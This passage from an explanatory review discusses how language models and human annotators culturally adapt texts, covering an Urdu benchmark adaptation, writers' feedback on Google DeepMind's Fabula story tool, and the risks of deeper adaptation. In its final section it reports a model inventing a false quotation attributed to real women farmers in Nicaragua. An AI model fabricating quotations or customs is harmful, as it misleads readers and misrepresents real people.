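Of the 17,846 items in the final set, 85% needed only translation and 13% needed adaptation. The other 2% had at first seemed impossible to adapt. In the honesty test, which has more questions about laws and beliefs, about a third of the items needed more than translation. The annotators also disagreed most on this test. For instance, some thought a question about changing dollars in France and Denmark needed only translation, while others considered it too Western.

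The sorting stage is the main advantage over *MET*, where the model adapted every situation, because it lets people leave an item unchanged. That could have prevented the replacement of chocolate bars with boxes of spinach stew in the Pakistani arithmetic problem. But handwritten adaptations aren't necessarily deeper. The rules mostly concern names, foods, holidays, laws and proverbs, and they forbid invented facts and scenarios. The annotators could replace an American driving rule with a Pakistani one, but they had little freedom to create a new situation.

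Hashmat and colleagues compared the edited Urdu with raw machine translation by testing chatbots on both. GPT-4o mini scored 50.6% on the edited honesty test and 47.8% on the raw one. This difference could come entirely from clearer Urdu, and the scores measure the chatbot's answers rather than the quality of the adaptation. Nobody compared the handwritten adaptations with corrected drafts from a model, so we can't tell from the two projects which procedure produces deeper texts.

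### What writers asked for

In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) instead asked writers what was wrong with a story tool of the same name. The Google DeepMind app plans a story as scenes, divides each scene into short "beats", and lets the writer revise the text or the plan. The team interviewed writing experts and held sessions with writers, 42 people in all, while the app was running on Gemini 2.5. Fabula is for writing new stories rather than adapting existing ones, but several of the complaints also apply to adaptation.

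Participants warned that a story could keep a Western plot and draw on other cultures only for "embellishments". One contrasted Aristotle's emphasis on cause and effect with the *Nāṭyaśāstra*, a classical Indian treatise on drama, which gives more weight to emotion. The same participant thought South Asian stories also focus more on events and less on characters' inner lives. These are broad generalizations, but they describe aspects of a story that would stay the same if only its customs were changed.

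In the sessions, one writer asked the Fabula app for a Muslim character, and it supplied "a generic Muslim name" and changed nothing else. The same writer wanted a sassy older woman like the Central Asian women she knew, but the app kept making the character bland. Another participant thought someone from the culture should do the evaluation.

Fabula's scoring program could make the problem worse. Its criteria include whether one main character has a goal that runs through the whole story, and whether the conflict escalates to a clear climax. Patil and colleagues count a focus on one protagonist and personal ambition as signs of individualism, so a story that became more collectivist on their survey could score lower on Fabula's criteria. The program's scores correlated fairly well (0.83) with people's preferences between stories, but that doesn't show that the program is fair to other storytelling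 traditions.

Writers also wanted finer control over changes. One found that a change to scene 3 didn't carry through to scene 6, where a character who should have been locked up was still free. For others, adding one character made the app rewrite the whole plot. Mirowski and colleagues responded by adding a way to lock parts of the plan. Someone adapting a story could use this to keep Emily's new job and her parents' blessing while changing how the family reaches its decision. The team intends to develop separate planning methods for other storytelling traditions, but hasn't tested whether they would produce deeper stories.

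### The risks of going deeper

Deeper changes are more likely to remove something important, as the match girl's survival shows. An editor can reduce this risk by listing, before the model starts, the events and effects that the adaptation must keep. Comparing both versions against the list would reveal that the girl's death is missing, which a measure of word frequencies might not.

A model can also invent things to make its changes convincing. Patil and colleagues rewrote a charity's report about women farmers in Nicaragua. In the original, the women thanked the organization and spoke about what "we" had learned. In the individualist version, one woman credits her own "drive and ambition". This is a false quotation from a real group of people, though in fiction it would be a change of character. Invented customs are just as dangerous in a lesson, because pupils elsewhere may learn them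 as facts. *Pak3H* requires replacements to be real, which is a sensible rule for factual texts, though a novelist needs more freedom.

The hardest mistake to catch is giving everyone in a country the same values. A wrong dish is easy to correct, but a plot in which Indian daughters always obey can seem authentic to an outsider, and may even satisfy a checker whose own family is like that. *Whose Norms?* (2026), which tests how models weigh a country's norms against a person's own preferences, warns that giving too much weight to the norms may reinforce stereotypes and pressure to conform. A model that gives too much weight to preferences, however, may ignore real obligations to other people.

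A more specific prompt can help with both problems. If the editor describes a family with a son in Dubai and a grandmother who has recently fallen, the model can base Lakshmi's hesitation on those details rather than on an assumption that all Indian daughters would hesitate.
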